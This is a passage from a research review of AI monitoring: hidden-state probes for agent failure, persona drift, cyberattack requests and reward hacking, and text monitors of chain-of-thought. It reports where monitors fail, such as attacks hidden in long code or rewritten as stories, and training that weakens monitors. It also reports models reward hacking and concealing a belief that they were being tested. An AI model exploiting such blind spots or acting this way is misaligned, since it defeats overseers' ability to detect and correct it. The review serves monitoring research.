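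Ruan and colleagues also replaced the probe with a classifier that used the probabilities of the action's tokens, the amount of text and the number of earlier error messages. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop at 95% recall, the savings fell from 41.6% to 9.9%. Adding these features to the probe did not help. The replacement classifier's inputs did not include the words of the task or the agent's actions, so the comparison does not show that the signal is absent from the visible text.

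In ALFWorld, a harder simulation of household chores, Qwen-2.5-7B's savings at the 95% target fell to 10.7%. Its average recall was slightly below all four targets, such as 94.3% at the 95% target. Qwen3-1.7B had few successful runs for calibration, so its gates stopped almost no runs and saved 2% to 4%.

### What a guarantee costs

For a firm guarantee, Ruan and colleagues fix the chosen gates and test them once on new runs. Suppose the gates stop none of $n$ successful runs. The lower bound on recall is then $0.05^{1/n}$, so certifying a recall of $\rho$ requires

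$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln\rho}.$$

Certifying a target of 98% requires 149 successful runs, and certifying 99% requires 299. A better probe cannot reduce these numbers, since they already assume the gates make no mistakes on the test runs. If the gates stop one successful run, certifying 99% with the same exact bound requires 473 successes. An agent that succeeds half the time would need about 600 runs to produce 299 successes.

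The calculation also assumes independent runs. Eight successes on the same task are weaker evidence than one success on each of eight tasks, because the gates may treat all attempts at a task alike. A guarantee for new tasks would require successes on many different tasks.

Collecting the training runs also uses tokens. If a developer generates 800 new runs to build the monitor and the monitor saves 60.2% of tokens on each later run, the developer must monitor about 1,330 runs before the savings equal the tokens used to generate the training runs. With savings of 17.2%, that number rises to about 4,650. Both figures leave out the computation needed to extract hidden states, and Ruan and colleagues did not measure savings in running time or money.

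### The same task, ten times

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues got much less favourable results on harder tasks. They used recorded runs of two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 500 software problems from SWE-bench, with ten attempts at each problem. They trained linear probes at four layers, on the hidden state of the last token the model had written after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns.

Within tasks, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. One Qwen probe reached 0.551, which remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The Laguna data rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or higher, but not a smaller effect. The Laguna test left out runs longer than 16,000 tokens, so it may have missed signals that appear only in long runs.

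A baseline with three features (the position in the text, its logarithm and the number of turns) beat the best Laguna probe on pooled AUROC at all four points, by 0.029 to 0.093, but within tasks this baseline was also at chance. Hidden states encoded the length of the text and the identity of the software project almost perfectly, so a probe trained on pooled runs could use plenty of information about the task.

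The researchers could predict an attempt's outcome better later in the run. In 63,657 runs of at least ten turns by three Llama models, a classifier using the visible text and actions had a within-task AUROC of 0.509 after one turn and 0.598 after ten. Prediction also worked better for weaker models. Across 17 models in another collection, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Weak agents may fail in more obvious ways, but these models differ in many other respects that could explain the gap.

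### How both results can hold

Ruan and colleagues put all attempts at a task in either the training set or the test set of each split, so a probe can't memorise the failure rates of the tasks it is tested on. But it can still learn that recipes with many stages usually end in failure, and recognise new ones in the test set. Because the reported AUROC pools easy and hard tasks, recognising the hard ones can raise it.

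With equal numbers of attempts per task, at most 1% of the failure–success pairs at the first gate in TextCraft, and at most 0.5% in WebShop, come from the same task. The AUROC of 0.86 after one round would therefore barely change if the probe ranked attempts at the same task at random.

Even then, stopping all eight attempts at an item the agent almost never manages to make would save many tokens and lose few successes. But the recall target counts successes over all tasks together, so the gates can keep 90% of them while stopping every successful attempt at the hardest tasks, where success may be most valuable.

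Some of the signal may still reflect how the attempt is going, not just how hard the task is. The models are small, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the failures of weaker agents are easier to detect. The steep rise for Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop also suggests that the hidden states carry new information in the second and third rounds, although search results could be making the task's difficulty easier to detect. A within-task AUROC on the same 800 runs would help settle this, as would a gate before the first action that reads only the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

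### How accurate an alarm has to be

Stopping a run wastes the tokens already used on it. Suppose a full attempt takes 100,000 tokens and succeeds half the time, and the agent has used 20,000 and needs another 80,000 to finish. Restarting gives a better chance of success per token only if the current attempt's chance has fallen below 40%, since 0.40/80,000 equals 0.50/100,000. If the monitor's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread and a within-task AUROC of 0.55, even the 10% of attempts it rates most likely to fail would still succeed about 42% of the time.

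Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested stopping policies on recorded runs, counting how many of 250 tasks an agent could solve with a fixed number of tokens. Their best policies chose the next task by expected success per token, estimated partly from another model's results. Adding an early monitor to such a policy lowered the total by 0.6 to 4.2 tasks, though every interval included zero. A policy that only stopped suspicious runs solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than one that chose tasks well.

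They then simulated monitors of different quality, each deciding after five turns whether to stop a run. Stopping runs helped only once a monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or about 0.93 with 5 million. The required AUROC rose to between 0.90 and 1.00 if the monitor's mistakes fell mainly on harder tasks. The early monitors they evaluated reached 0.50 to 0.55.

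The required AUROC is probably higher than in the simple example because a good policy attempts the most promising tasks first, so the tokens saved by stopping a run go to less promising ones. It also depends on the tasks and the budget. On runs by a stronger coding model, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens. These figures apply to monitors used to save computation, and an alarm that prevents an agent from deleting files could be worthwhile at a much lower AUROC.

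### Hard task, weak model or bad attempt

The right response to an alarm depends on why the run is failing. Retrying helps if the run failed by chance, but not if the task is beyond the model. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts at easy tasks and 10% of attempts at hard ones. If the two kinds are equally common, 90% of failures occur on hard tasks, where a retry works only 10% of the time. A score that detects difficulty will flag these failures and miss the failures on easy tasks, which a retry would usually fix.

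They then tested classifiers that read the text of runs by seven recent models, each of which had attempted 500 SWE-bench problems once. Difficulty, measured as the share of 16 other models that failed the problem, predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.92, while the text classifiers reached about 0.62. Adding the classifiers' scores to a predictor that already used difficulty and the model's identity changed the AUROC by an amount statistically equivalent to zero in all 18 versions tested.

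The classifiers seem partly to have recognised which model wrote the text. When two models attempted the same problem and only one failed, a typical classifier ranked the pair correctly 68% to 69% of the time if the generally weaker model had failed, but only about 42% of the time if the stronger one had. A classifier that recognised failing attempts should have done better than chance in both cases.

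Chance still matters a great deal. In a separate set of repeated runs by two older Llama models, differences between attempts by the same model at the same problem accounted for 42% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 53% for the difficulty of the problem. Retrying could therefore fix many failures. But a monitor can identify those failures early only if they already differ from successful runs in the first few rounds, and some may depend on a random choice made much later.

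In *The Geometry of Reasoning Failure*, Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin report a more promising result from the text alone. They track how an agent's reasoning moves between broad plans and fine details, and use the shape of this path to predict failure. The method had an AUROC of 0.89 for one coding agent and beat a baseline that used only length. On a set of science problems with five attempts each, using the method's score to screen out weak attempts raised accuracy from 58.2% to 68.0%. The method did not work on a multiple-choice science test or on another model's reasoning.

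### Settled, but not necessarily right

An agent may also fail because it adopts an interpretation too early and ignores later evidence. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this by running Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that require searching for documents. At a given step, they took the hidden state of each run and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs:

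$$\mathrm{Sim}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(h_i,h_j).$$

They compared the similarity of the hidden states with how much the number of steps varied between runs of the same question. If similar hidden states mean that the agent has settled on an approach, its runs should also have similar lengths. The table gives the correlations for the fourth step. A negative value means that greater similarity went with less variation in length.

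| Measure | Correlation with variation in length |
|---|---|
| Hidden-state similarity, all questions | −0.35 |
| Hidden-state similarity, easy questions | −0.57 |
| Hidden-state similarity, hard questions | −0.02 |
| Similarity of the retrieved text | −0.63 |
| Hidden-state similarity, controlling for retrieved text | 0.09 |

The association also appeared in two other models and was stronger on a second set of questions (−0.83). But in the main experiment, the documents the agent had read explain the association. Runs that find the same documents have similar hidden states and behave alike, and comparing the documents predicts their behaviour better than comparing the hidden states. The association disappeared on hard questions, where a warning would be most useful.

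Similarity also does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.903 for questions that the agent usually answered correctly and 0.932 for those where the agent kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that was not statistically significant. Probes trained to predict whether a single run would be correct had AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.56. The probes had little variation within questions to learn from, because the agent was right in all ten runs on 64 questions and wrong in all ten on 23.

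The measure compares runs, so a monitor has to start several for each question. With three partial runs per question, the measure distinguished stable from variable questions with an AUROC of 0.81 (95% interval 0.68 to 0.94). That result appears to come from an easier test that left out the middle 60% of questions. With all ten runs, the same features reached 0.97 on that test but only 0.73 when Mehta and Datta included every question.

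They also told the agent to commit to a strategy before its fourth step. Its runs varied 28% less than runs with a neutral instruction of the same length, but its accuracy did not improve. A system could use such a measure to help decide which questions need more samples or evidence, but it could not safely rely on the measure to skip checking an answer.

### Turns that reverse direction

*Geometry of Divergence* uses the path of hidden states to decide when an agent should do more reasoning. It takes the hidden state at the end of each user message and computes the cosine of the angle between successive steps. The cosine is 1 if the path continues straight and −1 if it reverses. A second measure, the variance slope, is positive if the hidden states spread out as the conversation continues and negative if they draw closer together.

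Across six combinations of model and task, failed conversations had slightly lower average cosines than successful ones, by 0.03 to 0.15, so their paths doubled back more. Failed conversations also had lower variance slopes, though the difference was not statistically significant in airline bookings. Neither comparison held the task fixed. In airline bookings, three replies in a row without a tool call made up 23.6% of three-action sequences in failed conversations and 9.1% in successful ones. A program could count these sequences without reading hidden states.

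The researchers then used the measures to switch on the model's thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before acting. They tested two Qwen3 models on simulated retail and airline customer service tasks from the τ-Bench benchmark. The table averages the four combinations of model and domain.

| When the model thinks | Tasks solved | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 24.1% | 104,800 |
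| First two turns | 34.9% | 99,500 |
| Every turn | 35.3% | 104,100 |
| First two turns, then when the path reverses | 39.4% | 91,900 |
| First two turns, then when the variance slope is high | 38.1% | 94,800 |

The paper's main result is a rise from 24.1% to 39.6% with 11.2% fewer tokens. The 39.6% matches the average when the better trigger is chosen for each combination. The gain also looks large because the comparison is with never thinking, and thinking on only the first two turns achieves most of it. The reversal trigger adds about 4.5 percentage points over thinking on those two turns, and its threshold also differed between combinations.

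It is unclear whether the triggers work by detecting failure. Successful conversations had higher variance slopes, yet the variance trigger switches on thinking when the slope is high. It therefore acts on turns that resemble those in successful conversations, and still improves on the first-two-turns policy. Perhaps occasional thinking helps at many points. Comparing the variance trigger with one that fires equally often but at random turns would test this.

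### Finding the failing step and repairing the run

Developers often want to know where a failure began. Zheng and colleagues gave transcripts of failed runs to seven small language models and trained a linear probe on each model's hidden state at the end of every step. They took the step with the highest score as the predicted cause. The hidden states therefore come from a model processing the transcript, not from the agents that produced it.

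On transcripts averaging nine steps, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B found the step labelled as the failure 47.6% of the time, while the best of three ways of asking the same model found it 14.3% of the time. On hand-made transcripts averaging 29 steps, the figures were 28.6% and 7.1%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode information that their answers leave out. When they strengthened the connection between attention heads that locate the failing step and heads that help write the answer, Qwen2.5-7B's own accuracy on the shorter transcripts rose to 30.2%.

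Larger models did better by answering the question directly. GPT-5.6 Terra found 52.4% of failing steps in the shorter transcripts, and Opus 4.8 found 39.3% in the longer ones. These percentages are based on only 63 and 28 test transcripts. The study also has no baseline that guesses from a step's position, although causes may cluster near the start of a run. Every test transcript contained a failure, so the results do not show how often the probe would raise an alarm in a successful run.

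Once a system has found a problem, it can return to an earlier point instead of abandoning the run. Dubey did this using simple checks rather than hidden states, such as recomputing a total from the agent's tool results. On 55 wrong runs, going back to the last step that gathered facts and sampling again repaired 16%. Repairs rose to 45% when the agent was also told which check had failed. Giving it the specific finding, which often included the correct total, repaired 36%, so the agent did not need the answer to recover. An alarm based on a hidden-state score alone would not give the agent a reason it could act on.

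### Drift away from the assistant persona

A model can also go off course in how it behaves towards a user. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered questions in its usual manner and while playing 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a bard. The assistant axis is the direction given by the difference between the model's average hidden state as an assistant and its average in the other roles. Projecting the hidden states of a new response onto this axis shows how close the model is to its usual persona.

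To see how this position changes in long conversations, Lu and colleagues had other models play users who asked for help with coding or writing, talked about emotional problems, or discussed the nature of AI. Each set had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed within their usual range during coding and writing, but moved well away from it in the emotional and philosophical conversations. The same pattern appeared with all three models and three simulated users.

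The latest user message largely determined the position of the next response, so the process was less gradual than the word "drift" suggests. An embedding of that message, a vector that represents its meaning, explained 53% to 77% of the variation in this position but only 10% of the variation in the change from the previous response. A classifier that reads user messages might therefore detect many of the same risks without hidden states, although earlier turns also influence what users write next.

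To test whether the position predicts harm, the researchers asked each model to play a role and answer a harmless question, then made a harmful request. The position during the first answer correlated with the rate of harmful answers to the second request at 0.39 to 0.52, accounting for 15% to 27% of the variance. An angel and a demon lay about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so distance is not harmful in itself. Because the researchers moved the models with role instructions, the test does not measure how often drift in an ordinary conversation leads to harm.

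Lu and colleagues also prevented the hidden state from moving too far. If $v$ is the assistant direction with length 1 and $\tau$ is the lowest allowed projection, their method replaces $h$ with

$$h'=h+\max(0,\;\tau-h\cdot v)\,v.$$

If the limit is 5 and the projection is 2, the method adds $3v$. If the projection is above 5, the method changes nothing. Applying it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to bypass safety training, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. In a replayed conversation with a simulated user in distress, the original Llama model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts, while the restricted version identified the distress and suggested contacting other people.

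## Running a monitor in deployment

Before running a detector on a live service, operators have to decide which hidden states to capture, how to combine the scores of thousands of tokens into one, how high that score must be to raise an alarm, and how the system should respond to one. Failures are likely to be much rarer in deployment than in most test sets, so a detector that looks accurate on balanced data can produce mostly false alarms in ordinary traffic.

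### Capturing the states

Software for serving large models batches many users' requests and splits each layer's work across several processors. Partway through a layer, no processor holds the complete hidden state. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes capturing the residual stream after the MLP's update, when the software has merged the partial results. Goodfire needed states only from the prompt, so it left out CUDA graphs, an optimisation that mainly speeds up generation. A monitor that runs during generation would have to support such optimisations or slow the service down.

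Storing hidden states takes a lot of space. In Llama-3.3-70B, each state has 8,192 numbers and takes up about 16 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so a million tokens would need 16 gigabytes for one layer and 1.3 terabytes for all 80. A monitor can avoid this by computing a score immediately and discarding the states. It can also compute step sizes and turning angles this way, since they need only the last two or three states.

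A linear probe on this model does 8,192 multiplications per token to compute the score, while a separate monitoring model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 8 billion, about a million times as many. But the probe needs the model's hidden states, which a company doesn't receive if it uses someone else's model through an ordinary text interface.

### One score from many tokens

A probe that scores every token needs a rule for combining the scores, and the best rule depends on how much of the text contains the problem. In the invented example below, text A is harmless but has one odd token, and text B contains a three-token attack. The moving average starts at zero, and each new value is the mean of the current token's score and the previous average.

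| Text | Token scores | Mean | Maximum | Highest moving average | Highest mean of three tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2, −2, 6, −2, −2, −2, −2, −2, −2, −2 | −1.2 | 6 | 2.25 | 0.67 |
| B | −2, −2, −2, −2, 4, 4, 4, −2, −2, −2 | −0.2 | 4 | 3.27 | 4 |

Of the four rules, only the maximum ranks the harmless text as more suspicious than the attack. But the mean ranks them correctly only because text B is short. With another 10,000 harmless tokens, text B's mean would fall to almost −2.

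The maximum token score has the opposite problem, because every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a text of a million harmless tokens would trigger a false alarm 63% of the time. Averaging scores over short windows reduces the effect of single odd tokens but keeps a brief attack visible.

### Thresholds and base rates

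Suppose a service handles a million requests and 1% of them end in failure. A monitor that detects 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of the other requests raises 8,000 true alarms and 49,500 false ones, so only 14% of its alarms are right. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of requests that fail, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

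At five minutes per alarm, people would need about 4,800 hours to check them all. The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.8% for half of the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate. If only one request in a thousand failed, 1.6% of the original monitor's alarms would be correct. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how often failures occur.

A probe's probabilities can mislead for the same reason. If half of its training examples were failures, a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 at that base rate. If only 1% of requests fail, the odds are 99 times lower, or 1 to 11, and the probability falls to about 0.08.

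If missing a failure is 20 times as bad as raising a false alarm, an alarm is worthwhile whenever the corrected probability of failure exceeds 1/21, or 4.8%, so a request at 8% may deserve one. The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Underlining a date that an entity probe flags does little harm if the date is right, whereas stopping an agent that is working correctly wastes its work. Interrupting a suspected loop falls in between, since the model can often continue.

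### Cyberattack probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how they built a monitor for a widely used model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their probes read the model's hidden states at one middle layer while it processes a prompt, and predict whether the user is asking for help with a cyberattack. The probes do not read the model's answer. The training data included attacks, ordinary prompts and harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a past data breach.

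The training prompts were short, but users can submit more than a million tokens. To test long prompts, the researchers hid attack requests in large amounts of code. They also tested conversations that gradually became malicious, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attacks as part of a story. The table gives error percentages for several probes and for two language models that read the prompt as text.

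| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1 | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 14.2 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3 | 7.8 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 44.8 |
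| Rolling attention probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 27.6 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.2 | 13.4 | 20.9 | 33.9 |

The mean misses nearly every long attack because harmless tokens dilute the signal. The moving average catches most of them but flags too much harmless text, including 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

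An attention probe learns which tokens to weight. It first passes each hidden state through a small neural network, which gives a vector $y_j$ for token $j$. One of its heads then computes

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot y_j}},$$

where $v$ scores the token and $q$ determines its weight. Even a large learned weight can be too small in a very long prompt. If one attack token has $q\cdot y=5$ and a million others have $q\cdot y=0$, the attack token receives only 0.015% of the total weight. Kramár and colleagues at one point describe the attention probe's problem as too many alarms on long prompts, but in their results it flags no harmless long prompts and misses 88% of long attacks.

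Their MultiMax probe takes the highest value of $v\cdot y_j$ in each head and sums them. The rolling attention probe, which they selected for further tests, computes attention-weighted averages over every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest. They also modified the attention probe using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs. The rolling attention probe and the AlphaEvolve probe both handled long prompts well after training only on short ones. Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the hidden states did not fit in the processors' memory.

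The researchers chose the threshold on validation data, weighting each error rate by how much they wanted to avoid that error: 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. They used the same weights to calculate an overall test error. They also trained each design from 100 random starting points. Choosing a better design reduced the overall error from 6.4% to 2.5% in a typical run, while choosing the best starting point usually reduced it much less.

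Kramár and colleagues report an overall error of 2.50% for one version of the rolling attention probe, compared with 2.04% for Flash, 2.21% for Pro and 3.71% for Flash Lite, a smaller model. These figures contradict their claim that the probe outperforms all the language models they tested. Applying the stated weights to the published error rates gives higher totals, such as 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the selected probe, so the reported totals must include further data or weights. Flash has a lower error than the probe by either calculation, but the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

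These results informed the probes that Google DeepMind has since deployed in Gemini. However, the selected probe missed 42% of attacks rewritten as stories, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A service can run a low-cost probe on every prompt and send only the uncertain cases to a more accurate language model. In the system Kramár and colleagues tested, prompts that score below a lower threshold are treated as harmless, those above an upper threshold are treated as attacks, and the rest go to the language model, Flash. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the combination had a lower error than the probe or Flash alone. A cheaper setting matched Flash's error at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving,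 because the uncertainty intervals for most settings overlap and the researchers chose the best settings from the test results.

A second stage can also check every alarm. In the example with a million requests, suppose a language model confirms 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 7,200 true alarms and 2,475 false ones, so 74% of the confirmed alarms are correct, and the language model has checked fewer than 6% of the requests. This calculation assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes, but the language model may well misclassify the same requests as the probe.

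McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested a similar design for a different purpose. Their probes read layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B and flag conversations in which the model's output could have serious consequences, such as those about medical symptoms. Three ways of combining tokens worked best: an attention-weighted average, an average weighted by the probe's own scores, and a plain mean. Using the highest mean from any window of tokens did worse on most of the data. They suggest that recognising high stakes often requires the whole conversation, whereas an attack can occupy a single passage.

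The best probe's AUROC averaged above 0.95 on development data. On the test sets, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected only 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language model detected 55%. If 1% of conversations were high-stakes, about 30% of the probe's alarms and 36% of the language model's would be correct. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should directly trigger actions that affect users, but that a probe with a higher false-alarm rate could serve as a first filter. The probe used about a millionth as much compute as the medium-sized language models whose performance it matched.

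In one two-stage system, a probe scores every conversation. A language model then reads and scores those whose probe scores are closest to the median, and the system averages their two scores. This combination did better than either the probe or the language model alone at a range of budgets.

The median rule suits the test data because half of the conversations there are high-stakes, so the median lies near the boundary between high and low stakes. In traffic where only 1% of conversations are high-stakes, the median conversation is plainly harmless, and the rule would use most of the language model's time on conversations that are easy to classify. Two fixed thresholds avoid this problem.

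The probes were trained on conversations written by GPT-4o. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples of the data they would monitor improved the results, and with more examples the probes outperformed a prompted version of Llama-3.3-70B itself. Operators may therefore gain more from labelling a small sample of real traffic than from refining the probe.

### Rounding and batch size

A model's hidden states also depend on the conditions it runs under. Computers round sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals, and the order can depend on how many requests share a batch. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the consequences in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 768 probes for sentiment and spam, three batch sizes and three number formats.

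When the probes read the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of their verdicts changed between sets of conditions. After 20 generated tokens, 2.8% changed, mostly because the generated text differed. The rate was about 0.15% when the runs had generated the same tokens and 12.9% when they had not. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size alone caused a quarter of the runs to generate a different token by the twentieth. In 32-bit format, changing the batch size didn't affect any tokens or verdicts.

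Most of these changes do not show up in accuracy. At the twentieth token, 2.8% of verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by an average of only 0.31 percentage points because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Khatri therefore recommends comparing verdicts example by example. For probes that read generated text, Khatri suggests either using software whose results do not depend on the batch or running the finished text through the model again under fixed conditions. Sentiment and spam are fairly easy to classify, so verdicts would probably change more often on harder tasks with low false-alarm rates.

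Trajectory scores may be more sensitive than these probes because they depend on small differences between long vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the batch size in bfloat16 typically moved a hidden state by 1.3% of its length. If a state has length 100 and a layer moves it by 10, independent errors of 1.3 at both ends would shift that step by about 1.8, or 18% of the step's length. The real effect is probably smaller, since states in neighbouring layers share much of their content and therefore much of their error. Khatri did not test step sizes or angles, but found that rounding reorders close neighbours and warns that monitors based on nearest neighbours or clusters are more exposed. The estimate of intrinsic dimension from the two nearest neighbours is one such score.

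### Moving a probe to another model

A new model normally needs new labels and a new probe, since its coordinates differ. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) avoids this by describing each hidden state by its angles to a fixed set of reference examples, called anchors. Suppose one model places two anchors at 0° and 90° in a plane and a new example at 30°. The example's angles to the anchors are 30° and 60°. A second model with the same arrangement rotated by 50° would give the same two angles.

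The researchers join the hidden states of all layers into one long vector $g(x)$ and compute

$$R(x)=\big(\theta(g(x),g(a_1)),\dots,\theta(g(x),g(a_k))\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between two vectors and $a_1,\dots,a_k$ are 300 or 600 anchors. The result has $k$ numbers whatever the model's size, so a probe trained on one model can read another. The new model only has to process the anchors once, without labels.

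The table compares the AUROC of such a probe on the model it was trained on with the AUROC of a probe transferred from another model. For each new model, the researchers chose the probe that had transferred best among the other models.

| Task | Same model | Transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe answers, Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Correct solution, after 128 tokens of mathematics | 0.818 | 0.780 |
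| Correct option, TruthfulQA with two choices | 0.891 | 0.731 |

The transferred probes kept an average of at least 85% of the AUROC above chance in each group of tasks. They lost more when Bakker and Louizos measured detection at a false-alarm rate of 10%, which is closer to how a monitor would work. Anchored probes also held up better than standard ones when the researchers fine-tuned the model after training the probe.

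Transfer can also fail without an obvious reason. On mathematics, transferred probes scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, close to chance, although a probe trained on that model's own states scored about 0.785. Transfer from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one worked well on exam questions, but transfer in the other direction did not. An operator would still need some labelled examples from the new model to check whether the probe works there.

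The mathematics result is also a pooled AUROC, so the probe may transfer only because models tend to find the same problems hard.

### Goodfire's reward-hacking probes

Reward hacking means satisfying the measure that training rewards without doing what the model's developers wanted, for example by finding the expected test results and copying them. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire reports that it tested three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. Goodfire counts recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution as typical examples, so the figures cover much more than deliberate sabotage.

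Goodfire first looked for a direction in the hidden states by taking the difference between the average hidden states for two sets of simple code examples. It then built probes to detect the signal. Goodfire reports that the probes catch cases that language models miss when reading the written reasoning, and that they work on data well beyond their training set. It proposes using the probes to pause runs and to find broken tasks that encourage cheating, so that developers can fix them before training continues.

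Such high rates reverse the base-rate problem. If 70% of runs involve reward hacking, and a monitor detects 80% of those runs and falsely flags 5% of the others, 97% of its alarms are correct. But pausing every flagged run would stop more than half of the training. The alarms are then more useful for ranking tasks by how often they lead to reward hacking.

### Do deployed monitors follow trajectories?

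None of the publicly described deployments uses the shape of a hidden-state trajectory. The Gemini probes read one layer. Anthropic's probes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse read all layers and cover both the request and the answer, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of papers from January 2026. Goodfire lists a deployment with the Japanese company Rakuten that detects personal data. Its probes read the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few active features. Companies may run monitors that they have not described.

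Reading all layers is not the same as measuring a path. A linear probe on every layer can give opposite weights to neighbouring layers and so respond to the direction of a step:

$$w\cdot h_\ell-w\cdot h_{\ell-1}=w\cdot(h_\ell-h_{\ell-1}).$$

A linear probe cannot compute the length of a step or the angle between two steps, because neither is a linear function of the states. The anchored representation does not capture the order of the layers, since shuffling them in the same way for every example leaves all the angles unchanged.

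Some monitors use the order of tokens by applying moving averages or windows to the probe's scores, not to the distances between hidden states. They do this to find short suspicious passages. The alarm for statement loops in *Circular Reasoning* similarly adds up the scores of successive sentences.

### Monitors that read text

*Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The usual monitor for an agent is a second frontier model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

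A language model used as a monitor can look for a new kind of failure as soon as someone describes it, while a probe needs labelled examples. The language model can also check an agent's claim that all tests passed against a log showing that one failed. But Kramár and colleagues point out that reading everything with a model as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost of the service. The volume can also be huge, as in the Anthropic investigation of 481 million transcripts that Goodfire mentions.

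In OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, text monitors that read a model's written reasoning outperformed those that saw only its actions, and longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. Asking the model follow-up questions improved monitoring further. A hidden-state probe cannot ask questions, but it could select the runs in which to ask them.

Models' written reasoning may become weaker evidence for monitoring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models and some architectural changes improved models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning could increase their control over what they write in it. OpenAI calls its measures of these abilities imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues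 (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, also report that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening in AISI's pre-deployment tests, some faster than they had expected.

Hidden states could then become more important, since a model computes them whether or not it writes anything down. But training a model against a monitor can weaken the monitor, even one that reads hidden states. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) includes such training among the ways written reasoning becomes less informative.

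After an alarm, a text monitor can quote the suspicious action and give a reason that people can check, while a probe gives only a number. If the number comes from the highest-scoring window, the system can also show where that window is. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, not faithful explanation, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Running extra copies of a large model takes a lot of compute, but a service would need to do so only after an alarm.

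### Access for outside overseers

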